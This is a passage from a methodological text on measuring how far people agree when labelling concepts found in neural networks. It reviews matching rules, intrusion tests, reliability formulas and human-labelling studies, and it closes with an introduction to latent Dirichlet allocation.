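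The 91% is probably a little high, partly because it isn't corrected for chance. Stanik and colleagues wrote the rules after inspecting some of the annotations, which is sensible but lets the rules adapt to the data. They counted 12 annotations as agreements because they judged that someone had forgotten to write down an obvious detail. About 20% of the annotations were blank, and two blanks seem to have counted as a match. When the annotators later grouped the topics into broader themes, they often chose different levels of detail. For example, one separated bills, payments and contracts, while the other put them together. They then settled on a shared list of 11 themes, some with sub-themes, and agreed on the themes for 85% of topics.

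Even so, anyone can see what the 91% means and recalculate it under other rules. If a paper reports only that two labellers "agreed" on 91% of concepts, "agreed" could mean anything from choosing the same word to naming the same general area.

Lenient matching rules also make chance matches more common. Researchers can measure this by applying the rule to labels for different concepts, as Dₑ does in Krippendorff's alpha. If a rule matches 60% of label pairs for the same concept and 20% of pairs for different concepts, alpha is about 0.5. If a more lenient rule matches 90% and 80%, alpha is still about 0.5, and the extra 30 points of raw agreement came entirely from the leniency.

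### Embedding similarity

A softer approach replaces the yes-or-no rule with a degree of similarity. A language model turns each label into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researcher computes the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b, just as Paulo and Belrose did to match SAE features across seeds:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Stanik and colleagues grouped their tweets using a model called SBERT, which was trained partly to predict how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. A model like this might score "wheel" and "tyre" at 0.8 and "wheel" and "round thing" at 0.5 (both figures are invented), and the agreement score would be the average over all pairs. The researcher doesn't have to compile a list of synonyms, and anyone with the same model can reproduce the result.

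The result still depends on a judgement, which is now built into the embedding model. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to rank the parts of GPT-2 by how well their stored descriptions matched a query, then reworded the query and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50 with one embedding model and 0.85 with another. Embeddings can also pick up irrelevant details. Stanik and colleagues found clusters of tweets that shared patterns of digits, and had to mask phone numbers to remove these clusters.

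Embeddings can also give high similarity scores to labels that are related but incompatible. The opposite labels from the immigration example, "No prison, deportation" and "Prison, then deportation", share most of their words and would probably score as very similar. Before relying on a similarity score, a researcher should check it against a sample of pairs that people have judged by hand.

### Intrusion tests

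An intrusion test avoids the matching problem because people don't have to write labels. They see a group of items that supposedly belong together, plus one that doesn't, and try to pick out the intruder. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2009 to evaluate topic models, using a topic's most probable words and one outsider. Stanik and colleagues illustrate it with "orange", "grapefruit", "mandarin", "lime" and "cat". Accuracy is easy to calculate because there is a right answer.

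In their own version, they showed two annotators two tweets from one topic and one from another. Both found the intruder in 190 of 200 trials, only one did in 7, and neither did in 3.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features. Each trial showed four short passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, with the active words highlighted. They highlighted random words in the intruding passage so that the formatting wouldn't reveal it. They took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and averaged 65%, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations.

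The number of options affects these figures, so raw accuracies from different studies aren't comparable. Converting them to the same scale as kappa helps. An accuracy of 65% with five options becomes (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.56. The two annotators of the tweets averaged about 97% with three options, which becomes about 0.95.

Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if no one can describe it briefly, as long as a person can tell which inputs activate it. This makes the intrusion test a good way to tell whether a disagreement over labels comes from the wording or from the concept. If people give many different labels but reliably spot the intruder, they can see the pattern and are naming it differently. If they can't spot the intruder either, better labelling probably won't help.

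But a high score doesn't show that people would interpret the concept the same way. Someone who sees wheels and someone who sees round things will both reject a picture of a dog. To reveal the difference, the intruder would have to be round but not a wheel, such as a dinner plate. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on how the researcher picks intruders. In one trial that both annotators of the tweets failed, the topics were nearly identical except for their hashtags, "VeryMeRewards" and "VeryMeTuesday", and neither annotator had noticed the difference.

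### One concept, three labels

Disagreement between labellers matters for evaluation because the label is what most evaluations score. The usual procedure treats the label as a prediction, in which the concept should be active on inputs that fit the label and inactive on the rest. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the concept is active. Recall is the share of the concept's active inputs that fit the label. The F1 score combines them:

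F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a concept is active on 100 out of 1,000 image patches, and three labellers call it "wheel", "vehicle" and "tyre tread". The counts below are invented.

| Label | Patches that fit the label | Of these, concept active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 110 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Vehicle | 300 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
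| Tyre tread | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The concept and its activity are the same in every row, so the F1 of 0.48 comes from the labeller picking too general a word. A reader who saw only that score might conclude that the model had learned something muddled. Label choice can also distort a comparison between two extraction methods if the labellers for one of them happened to prefer broader terms.

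Which labeller scores best also depends on the measure. "Vehicle" scores highest on recall, "tyre tread" on precision and "wheel" on F1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 such measures for this kind of bias. Its motivating example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). "Animal" gets perfect recall because it fits every picture that activates the neuron, and "dog" gets perfect precision because every dog activates it.

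They turned this into two tests. In one, they randomly deleted half of the inputs that a neuron's correct description applied to, which made the description too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of inputs it applied to, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. On real neurons, recall never fell when the description became too broad, and precision fell for only 46% of neurons when the description became too narrow. F1 passed both tests, as did four other measures, including the ordinary correlation between the description and the neuron's activity.

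Perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels with people is to show them a concept's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. A rater who sees ten wheels will accept "vehicle part" and may well accept "object". Broad labels can also raise agreement between labellers, at least under a lenient matching rule. So a remedy for disagreement that pushed labellers towards vaguer words could improve both agreement and recall while making the labels less informative.

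The choice of measure matters even more for rare concepts. In the example above, a label that fitted no patches would have an accuracy of 90%, because the concept is inactive on 900 of the 1,000 patches. Many SAE features are active on far fewer than one input in ten, so for them such a label would have an even higher accuracy. The kappa example had the same problem, since agreement was high mainly because nearly every label was acceptable.

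### What unreliable raters do to a correlation

Someone also has to decide which inputs fit the label, and people make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether concepts such as "lizard" were present in photographs. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even though the researchers had picked unambiguous concepts.

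An error rate of 13% can badly distort an evaluation when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 photographs contain a lizard. A worker with this error rate would correctly mark 87 of them, but would also mark 1,287 photographs without a lizard. A neuron that responded to every lizard and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with the worker's answers. If half of the photographs contained lizards, the correlation would be 0.74.

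Unreliable scores weaken correlations in a similar way. The attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, gives the size of the effect:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose researchers want to know whether an automated score for labels tracks their quality, as judged by people. Suppose also that the true correlation is 0.70, the automated score has a reliability of 0.90 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.40. The researchers should expect to observe a correlation of 0.70 × √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.42. With only 20 concepts, a correlation needs to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so they might well conclude that the automated score doesn't work.

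Researchers who know the reliabilities of the human ratings and the automated score can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. This correction assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to each other. If people and the automated score both rate fluent labels higher, whether or not the labels are correct, the observed correlation will be too high. Automated scores also have errors, since a language model may score the same label differently on another run.

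### Averaging several raters

The standard remedy for noisy ratings is to average several of them. If one rating has a reliability of ICC(1), the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k ratings:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1)]

Wong and Paritosh tested this on a well-known dataset in which 13 people rated how similar 353 pairs of words were. A single rating had a reliability of 0.590 and the 13-person average had a reliability of 0.950, almost exactly what the formula predicts. They then collected two new rounds of ratings from crowd workers, with 13 ratings per pair in each round. Individual ratings from the two rounds agreed at 0.574 by Krippendorff's alpha, and the averages agreed at 0.940. With just two ratings per pair, the formula predicted well how reliability rises as more ratings are averaged.

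They recommend reporting both the single-rater figure, which shows how consistent the rating process is, and the average's figure, which shows how far to trust the final scores. If a paper reports only the higher figure, a large number of raters can make up for a vague rating scale without readers noticing. The formula also assumes that new raters are like the existing ones. For this reason, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which uses language models from several providers as judges, treats the prediction as an upper bound.

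Researchers can't average free-text labels. They can take a majority vote if they first choose a rule for deciding which labels match, but Wong and Paritosh know of no formula for the reliability of a majority vote equivalent to the one for averages. They suggest estimating it by repeating the exercise with new people, or by resampling the existing ratings to simulate a repeat.

Voting can be very unreliable for yes-or-no judgements about rare concepts. The crowd-sourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, the probability that a lizard is present is only about 6% if one rater reports it. If two raters independently report a lizard, the probability rises to 31%, so they are still more likely to be wrong than right. With three, it rises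 to 75%. When the researchers used an image model's guess as the prior, they needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

They also had to decide how to divide a limited budget between raters and images. For most budgets, the best results came from using only one or two raters per image, depending on the prior, and spending the rest on more images. Having everyone rate everything is useful for measuring agreement, but it can waste money when the goal is to score labels.

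### A case with an ICC of 0.066

The ratings in a study by Chouman and colleagues show that a low agreement figure can be hard to interpret. Their Manifestation Unit Protocol stores statistics about each part of a model in fixed fields, so that a chatbot can answer questions such as "What does dimension 63 encode?" They applied it to several models, including an image generator and an image classifier. For each of these two, nine people of varying expertise rated the chatbot's answers on a five-point scale for seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and coherence. They rated explanations rather than short labels, but the statistical problem is the same.

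The table gives the averages across the seven qualities. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Measure | Image generator | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, single rater | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| ICC, average of the raters | 0.377 | 0.353 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Same score | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Scores within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |

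Even the averages of nine raters have poor reliability by the usual cut-offs. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.60 for the image generator would require about 22 raters like these, and reaching 0.75 would require about 43. The attenuation formula implies that a perfect measure of the quality these raters agree on would correlate at only about 0.26 with one person's scores.

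Chouman and colleagues argue that the raters agreed well, since 78% of paired scores were within one point of each other. But the average score was about 4, and when most scores are high, many pairs will be close by chance. In an invented example, raters ignore the answers and give a 5 in 35% of cases, a 4 in 40%, a 3 in 18%, a 2 in 5% and a 1 in 2%. Their average would also be about 4, and they would give the same score 32% of the time and be within one point of each other 76% of the time. The near-zero values of alpha and kappa also suggest that the raters agreed little more than chance would predict, so the 78% is very weak evidence of agreement.

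They attribute the low ICC to differences in expertise. Experts gave lower scores than beginners, by 0.41 points for the image generator and 0.65 for the classifier. ICC(2,1) does penalise differences in strictness, as with the rater who was always a point lower. If the raters differed only in strictness, they would still agree about which answers were better, and a low ICC would be fairly harmless.

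The gap between beginners, intermediates and experts looks too small to explain the low ICC. For the image generator, about 46% of paired scores differed by one point and 22% by two or more. The average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer is therefore at least 1.3, so the variance among those ratings is at least 0.66. Differences between the three groups account for only about 0.05 of this variance, assuming equal numbers in each group. Removing them would raise the ICC from 0.066 to roughly 0.07, and the same calculation for the classifier also gives about 0.07. This rough estimate leaves out any differences in strictness between raters in the same group.

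The researchers also say that the raters agreed on which of the seven qualities deserved higher scores. They measured this with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement on a ranking to 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.260 and 0.083, which is weak support for the claim. Raters could also agree that the answers were more coherent than useful without agreeing on which answers were good.

A narrow range of quality is a more promising explanation. All the answers about a given system came from the same chatbot, which drew on the same kind of stored statistics, so they may have been about equally good. The ICC is the share of variance due to real differences between items, so it will be low if the items barely differ, however careful the raters are. Based on the figures above, the differences in quality that the raters agreed on had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. If that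 standard deviation had been one point and the raters just as noisy, the ICC would have been about 0.60.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* included two anchor answers that were trivially easy to tell apart, but left them out of the agreement statistics because they would have inflated the result.

A narrow range can't fully explain the low agreement, since more than a fifth of paired scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The published figures also don't show that the answers were similar in quality, because raters who couldn't tell good answers from bad ones would produce the same low ICC. Including some deliberately bad answers, such as fluent descriptions of the wrong dimension, would help to distinguish these explanations. Lower scores for those answers would support the narrow-range explanation. If raters gave them a 4 like everything else, the average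 scores would mostly reflect how much people like well-written text.

Interviews could test whether expertise explains the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* interviewed its raters to learn why they disagreed, and tried to separate measurement error from real differences in approach. If experts can point to a specific flaw that beginners missed, averaging their scores with everyone else's would dilute that information.

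## How far people agreed in experiments on model concepts

Researchers have tested agreement on model concepts in two main ways. Some asked people to write their own labels and compared the results, while others showed people a label somebody else had written and asked whether it fitted. Agreement has been much higher with the second method, often above 90%, which suggests that people endorse a proposed label more readily than they come up with the same one themselves. The studies from before 2025 are only preliminary evidence, because they all used image classifiers and had at most a few dozen participants.

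### Five people sort 1,502 heat maps

The most detailed early study is *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, by Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018). They started from a network that identifies bird species and picked 12 species, with 691 photographs between them. The layer they wanted to explain had 4,096 neurons, too many for anyone to label, so for each species they trained a small add-on network that reproduced the classifier's scores with five units. For each photograph they kept the smallest set of units that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species. They drew a heat map for each of these units, showing which part of the bird it responded to. This gave 1,502 maps, about two per photograph.

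Five annotators sorted each species' maps into groups on a screen and named the groups. They could create, merge and rearrange groups, and leave out any map they couldn't place. The maps from different units were mixed together, so the annotators looked for patterns in the pictures rather than trying to describe a particular unit.

In most species, the annotators left 20–40% of the maps unnamed. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background. Others made sense to the annotator, but there were too few similar maps to form a group. The annotators mostly agreed on which maps to skip. The most common outcome for a map was that all five people named it, and the second most common was that nobody did. For the average pair of annotators, both had named 79% of the maps that at least one of them had named.

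Comparing the groups is harder because two people can divide the same maps differently as well as name them differently. Suppose two invented annotators, Ana and Ben, have both named the same 100 maps. The table shows how many maps each of Ana's groups has in common with each of Ben's.

| | Ben's "eye" | Ben's "head" | Ben's "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's "eye" | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Ana's "wing" | 0 | 5 | 45 |

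The matching then works as follows:

1. Ignore the names and look only at the counts.
2. Pair the groups one to one so that the paired groups share as many maps as possible. Here Ana's first group goes with Ben's first (30 maps) and her second with his third (45 maps). Ben's "head" has no partner.
3. Divide the shared maps by the total. Agreement is 75/100, or 0.75.
4. Repeat the exercise, but let one group match several groups on the other side. Ana's "eye" can now match both Ben's "eye" and his "head", which adds 15 maps and raises agreement to 0.90.

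The other ten maps count as disagreements under both rules.

In the real data, mean agreement was 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 when one group could match several, so much of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the bird. The one-to-one average ranged from 0.69 for the mallard and the common tern to 0.96 for the red-winged blackbird. On the green-tailed towhee, one pair of annotators reached only 0.52 with one-to-one matching, but every pair reached at least 0.85 when one group could match several.

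Both averages somewhat overstate agreement. They leave out the maps that only one of the two annotators named, and counting those as disagreements would lower 0.78 to about 0.62 and 0.91 to about 0.72. Neither average is corrected for chance. If Ana and Ben had sorted their maps at random into groups of the same sizes, they would still have scored about 0.40 under the first rule and 0.50 under the second. Correcting their scores of 0.75 and 0.90 for this, as kappa does, gives 0.58 and 0.80. The correction for the real annotators depends on their group sizes, but it can't be negligible when they are sorting maps into a handful of body parts.

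### Same group, different name

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then checked whether the matched groups had compatible names. Names matched exactly if they were equivalent, including synonyms such as "beak" and "nose". A looser rule also accepted pairs where one name covered part of the other, such as "wing" and "open wing", or "wing" and "wing and eye". The table gives the share of maps in compatible groups for nine of the species, using one-to-one matching, and the average for all 12.

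| Species | Exact match, average | Exact match, lowest and highest pair | Broader or narrower also accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 0.98 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.99 |
| Crested auklet | 0.91 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.97 |
| Laysan albatross | 0.65 | 0.45–0.92 | 0.99 |
| Northern fulmar | 0.64 | 0.15–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mallard | 0.61 | 0.20–0.89 | 0.99 |
| Common tern | 0.57 | 0.06–0.97 | 1.00 |
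| Brewer's blackbird | 0.56 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.98 |
| Black tern | 0.49 | 0.09–0.96 | 0.99 |
| Green jay | 0.37 | 0.19–0.93 | 1.00 |
| All 12 species | 0.57 | | 0.98 |

Exact matches varied widely between pairs of annotators. For Brewer's blackbird, one pair had no equivalent names and another had only equivalent names, although everyone had seen the same maps. With only five annotators, one person with unusual naming habits affects four of the ten pairs, so a low average may reflect that person more than the concepts.

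The figures in the last column are close to perfect, but the rule is generous. It accepts "wing" and "wing and eye" as agreement, although only one of them mentions the eye. The figures also cover only groups that had already been matched, and a map in which two people saw different things would often have ended up in groups that didn't match. Multiplying the averages for the two steps gives a rough estimate that 44% (0.78 × 0.57) of the maps named by both annotators were in matching groups with equivalent names. Accepting broader and narrower names raises this to about 76%. Some of the remaining pairs had clearly different meanings, such as "tail" and "wing", and others included names too vague to compare, such as "multiple parts captured".

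The choice between a broader and a narrower name can affect what people conclude about the model. According to one annotator's labels, the network recognised 88% of the black-capped vireos from the eye alone, which might reasonably worry a developer. But in one published matching between two annotators, one person's "eye" corresponded to three of the other's groups, called "eye", "head" and "head and wing". If the network was recognising the birds by their heads, its behaviour would seem much less odd.

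The annotators agreed fairly well about regions of photographs, but they would probably have agreed less if they had needed to find one label for each unit. The maps came from five units, and the researchers found that a unit's most common name covered only about half of its named maps. So a single annotator would typically have given several names to one unit.

The 2019 paper on ACE by Ghorbani and colleagues included a simpler test, in which people described sets of image segments in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words. By the sum-of-squares formula from the vocabulary problem, two participants would match a little under 40% of the time. That is higher than the rate of under 20% that Furnas and colleagues found for spontaneous words, partly because synonyms were counted together.

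### Early studies that proposed a label

People appear to agree much more when they only have to accept or reject a label. Graziani and colleagues asked 30 people to evaluate concepts they had extracted from an image classifier. In the first task, participants saw five image regions, four that activated the same concept and one that belonged to another. They identified the odd one out 88% of the time, or 0.85 after correcting for guessing. In the second task, they saw three images of each concept and labelled it themselves. In the third, they said whether they agreed with labels that other participants had proposed, and more than 91% agreed on every question.

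The researchers didn't score the second task for agreement, though it could have shown how often people write the same label. They write that all the participants labelled all the images accurately, and illustrate the answers for two concepts with word clouds. "Accurately" is hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct label of an extracted concept in advance. Agreement in the third task was lowest for concepts from dog breeds, where people disagreed about what kind of animal they were looking at.

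The answers behind the 91% figure also don't show whether participants would have noticed a bad label. If exactly 91% of people accepted each label, kappa would be 0, even if the labels were good.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study by some of the same researchers, has the same problem. The researchers split polysemantic neurons into separate concepts, such as apples and sports scenes, and tested the results on eight people, three of them experts. To avoid picking favourable examples, they used concepts from the first eight neurons in the layer and chose images at random from those that most strongly activated each concept. The participants found every intruder. They also judged whether a given label suited each of four sets of images, and agreed 97% of the time.

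With eight people and four labels, 97% means 31 answers out of 32. The one dissenter was an expert who was offered "curvy" and preferred "sinusoidal". A sine wave is a particular kind of curve, so the expert probably saw much the same pattern as everyone else but wanted a more specific label. If all eight people had written their own labels for those images, they might have used several different words. The researchers did ask for free labels for two other concepts, but they show the answers as a word cloud and don't report how well they agreed.

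### Comparing free-text labels from 72 people

Newer studies have used larger samples, and one compared free-text answers numerically. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) introduces an image classifier that must base its decisions on a short list of concepts it learns by itself, and compares it with an earlier model called BotCL. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, nine about each model. In some questions, they looked for an intruder among five images, and in others they chose the image that would complete a set. In the rest, they saw a set of images and had to name the concept in one or two words, or write "no pattern" if they couldn't.

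De Santis and colleagues turned the names into embeddings with a small language model and measured their similarity. The names for their own model's concepts were more alike than the names for BotCL's concepts, by up to 0.35. Participants were also better at finding intruders (by up to 25%) and completing sets (by up to 64%) with their model's concepts than with BotCL's. These are the largest differences, so the typical advantage was smaller.

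The same people labelled both sets of concepts, so differences in vocabulary or background can't explain why their labels were closer for one model than for the other. At least some of the disagreement must come from the concepts themselves. Better extraction could therefore reduce disagreement before anyone tries to standardise the labels.

Similarity scores leave some doubt about the size of the effect. Two people who both write "no pattern" give identical answers although neither has found a concept, so including such answers would make a model with incoherent concepts look better than it should. An average similarity is also hard to judge without knowing how similar the names for unrelated concepts are. The sample was mostly male and concentrated among people in their twenties, who may share more vocabulary than the general public.

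The researchers point out that one of the study's own intruder questions also had two ways to reach the right answer, because participants could identify the odd image as the only bird or as the only animal with a black coat.

### Rating labels for text concepts

Studies of text concepts have mostly asked people to rate labels written by a language model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, trained classifiers on seven collections of text, including film reviews, news articles and citations in scientific papers. Each classifier used 20 concepts, and a language model summarised each concept in up to ten words. Forty-two people recruited through the website Prolific saw three top examples of a concept and rated how much they agreed with its summary, from 1 to 5. Three people rated each concept.

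The average ratings were high, from 4.14 for scientific citations to 4.63 for news articles. They don't show how closely each concept's three raters agreed, and participants never wrote their own labels. Some of the high ratings may also mean that people agreed there was no pattern. The researchers told the language model to answer "No relation found" if the examples had nothing in common, and participants rated the summaries of all the concepts, apparently including those. Only 12 of the 20 concepts for restaurant reviews had a clear meaning by the researchers' measure, but the average rating for that collection was still 4.23.

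People seem to have given higher ratings where the concepts were easier to recognise, rather than simply clicking "agree" every time. Sun and colleagues also ran an intrusion test on the same concepts. Participants found the intruder among four passages 70% of the time for scientific citations and 90% for film reviews and news, or 0.60 and 0.87 after correcting for guessing. Across the seven collections, the average rating of the summaries had a correlation of 0.88 with intruder accuracy, although seven points are not many.

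This study also supports the idea that the extraction method matters. For scientific citations, accuracy was 70% for concepts from the researchers' own method but only 35% for those from an older method, ProtoTEx, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Each figure comes from 60 answers.

### Two researchers and 40 SAE features

In the most recent study, *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that explains SAE features in Gemma 2, a Google language model. The agent describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. One feature, for example, is active on words about cats and, when strengthened, makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. A labeller who looked only at the activating examples would write something like "cats", while one who looked only at the effects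 would write "affection". Each label would be correct but cover only half of the feature's role. Among features for which the agent had found good descriptions of both what activates them and their effects, the two differed in meaning 70.7% of the time.

Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the explanations of 40 features without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. When the ratings were converted to pass or fail, one researcher agreed with the automated verdicts on 95.0% of the features and the other on 92.5%. The rank correlations between their ratings and the automated scores were 0.809 and 0.777.

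These figures measure each person's agreement with a program, which can be quite different from the two people's agreement with each other. The percentages imply that one researcher differed from the program on two of the 40 features and the other on three, so the two researchers gave the same verdict on 35, 37 or 39 features, depending on how many of those differences they shared. The rank correlations are less reassuring, because two people whose ratings each have a correlation of about 0.8 with the same score could have one as low as 0.26 with each other, although such a low value would be unusual.

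Their verdicts are still more informative than most of the endorsement figures above, because correlations of about 0.8 with the automated scores are only possible if the researchers rated some explanations lower than others. But two specialists are a very small sample, and they probably share assumptions about what a good explanation looks like. They also judged full explanations with supporting evidence, which is a different task from choosing a short label.

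### Is endorsing a label easier than producing one?

The results suggest this, but the tasks have very different baselines. The last column of the table shows the score participants would get if they ignored the examples. For the rating tasks, this is the score they would get by accepting every label.

| Study | What people did | Result | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamidi-Haines and colleagues | Grouped and named heat maps | 0.57 exact names, 0.98 with broader or narrower names | Unknown, but above 0 |
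| Ghorbani and colleagues | Described segments in one word | 56% used the top word or a synonym | Low |
| De Santis and colleagues | Named concepts in one or two words | Similarity up to 0.35 higher than for a rival model | Similarity of unrelated names |
| Graziani and colleagues | Judged other participants' labels | Over 91% agreed | 100% |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Judged given labels | 97% agreed | 100% |
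| Sun and colleagues | Rated a language model's summaries | 4.14–4.63 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Rated explanations without seeing the program's scores | 95.0% and 92.5% agreed with the program | Share of explanations the program passed |

Participants in three of the four rating studies could have scored perfectly by accepting everything. Participants in the studies that asked for labels had to look at the examples to have much chance of matching anyone else. The concepts also differ, since body parts of birds have familiar names but a pattern in scientific citations may not. No study in the table asked the same people to produce and endorse labels for the same concepts and then scored both tasks for agreement. Graziani and colleagues and O'Mahony and colleagues had participants do both tasks but scored only the endorsements.

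Even if no participant is careless or suggestible, people could endorse a label more often than they write the same one, because a concept can have several good labels. A carefully measured gap between the two rates could therefore reflect only this. Suppose that a concept has two equally good labels, that half of the participants would write each one, and that everyone would accept either. Endorsement will be 100%, but two people will write the same label only 50% of the time. With five equally good labels, the chance of a match falls to 20%.

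The bird study fits this explanation well. Accepting broader and narrower names raised agreement from 0.57 to 0.98, so most people who wrote different names for a matched group could probably have accepted each other's names. The expert who preferred "sinusoidal" is a partial exception, because they rejected a label that was true but too general.

A more worrying explanation is that a proposed label changes what people notice. When people labelled topics, they often started from a few words that stood out and fitted the rest around them. A proposed label could give everyone the same starting point. In Müller's railway experiment, fewer than half of the labels for the irrelevant concept mentioned the clothing its images had in common. If Müller had proposed "people in blue jeans", most participants would probably have agreed, since it was true of every image, but they might have accepted "person"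 just as readily.

A high endorsement rate is a sign of quality if people accept a label because it is one of several good ones, but it is close to worthless if they would accept almost anything that is true of the top examples. The ratings collected by Sun and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since both sets varied in a sensible way. The 91% and 97% figures can't show which is the case, because neither of the studies behind them describes including labels that participants should have rejected.

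A fairly cheap experiment could separate the explanations. One group of people would write labels for a set of concepts. A second group would rate those labels, mixed with deliberately vague ones and with labels taken from similar but different concepts. For example, the seven people who accepted "curvy" might also have accepted "sinusoidal", "round" or "striped". If they accepted the first and rejected the last two, their approval of "curvy" would be some evidence that the label fits. Including wrong labels is just as important when testing a remedy for disagreement. Without them, a study that asked people whether a topic model's labels fitted could easily report agreement above 90%, whether or not the topic model had helped.

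## How a topic model finds a common theme

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It could in principle sort people's labels, and captions of the images that activate a concept, into themes that nobody chose in advance. The themes depend on what the researcher treats as a document and as a word. With extracted concepts, the researcher has several quite different choices, including treating the concepts themselves as words.

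### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan described in 2003. It starts from a deliberately crude story about how people write. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, illustrate it with two topics. The money topic gives a probability of 1/3 to each of "money", "loan" and "bank", and the river topic gives 1/3 to each of "river", "stream" and "bank". Writing a document then takes three steps:

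1. Choose a mix of topics for the document, such as half money and half river.
2. For each word, pick a topic at random according to the mix.
3. Pick a word at random from that topic.

The probability that any given word in the document is w is therefore

P(w) = P(w | topic 1) × P(topic 1) + P(w | topic 2) × P(topic 2) + …

In a document that is half money and half river, "bank" has a probability of 1/3 and "money" has a probability of 1/6.

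Fitting LDA means inferring the topics and mixes that probably produced the words in a collection. The input is a table of how often each word occurs in each document, called a bag of words because it ignores word order. The researcher also chooses the number of topics, T, and two smoothing constants, α and β. Smoothing is like adding α imaginary words from each topic to every document, and β imaginary occurrences of each word to every topic. Steyvers and Griffiths found that α = 50/T and β = 0.01 worked well for many collections.

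A topic model produces a list of word probabilities for each topic and a list of topic shares for each document. In one example, a model extracted 300 topics from over 37,000 passages of educational text. The most probable words in one topic were "drugs" (0.069), "drug" (0.060) and "medicine" (0.027), and in another they were "red" (0.202), "blue" (0.099) and "green" (0.096).

### Updating one word

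There are several ways to fit LDA. Griffiths and Steyvers (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, used Gibbs sampling, which begins by giving every word in the collection a random topic. The algorithm then goes through the collection one word at a time, removes the word's current topic from the counts and draws a new one. The probability of drawing topic j is proportional to

(C_wj + β) / (C_j + Wβ) × (C_dj + α) / (C_d + Tα)

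Here C_wj is the number of other occurrences of the word that currently have topic j, and C_j is the number of other words that have topic j. C_dj is the number of other words in the same document that have topic j, and C_d is the number of other words in the document. W is the size of the vocabulary. The first fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic, and the second measures how common the topic is in the document.

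Suppose the algorithm has reached the word "bank" in a document with seven other words, one of which currently has the money topic and six the river topic. Across the collection, each topic has 20 words, including 8 occurrences of "bank" for money and 6 for river. The vocabulary has five words, α is 1 and β is 0.01. The calculation (with invented counts) is

money: (8.01 / 20.05) × (2 / 9) ≈ 0.089

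river: (6.01 / 20.05) × (7 / 9) ≈ 0.233

Dividing each number by their sum gives a 28% chance of money and a 72% chance of river. River is more likely because the rest of the document is mostly about rivers, even though "bank" is slightly more typical of the money topic. If six of the other words had the money topic and one had the river topic, the chance of money would be 82%.

Researchers discard the first passes through the collection because most of the counts still reflect the random start. Steyvers and Griffiths generated 16 short documents from the money and river topics and ran the algorithm for 64 passes. It recovered a money topic with probabilities of 0.32 for "money", 0.29 for "loan" and 0.39 for "bank", and a river topic with 0.25 for "river", 0.40 for "stream" and 0.35 for "bank". The true values were all 0.33, so the estimates were reasonable for so little text.

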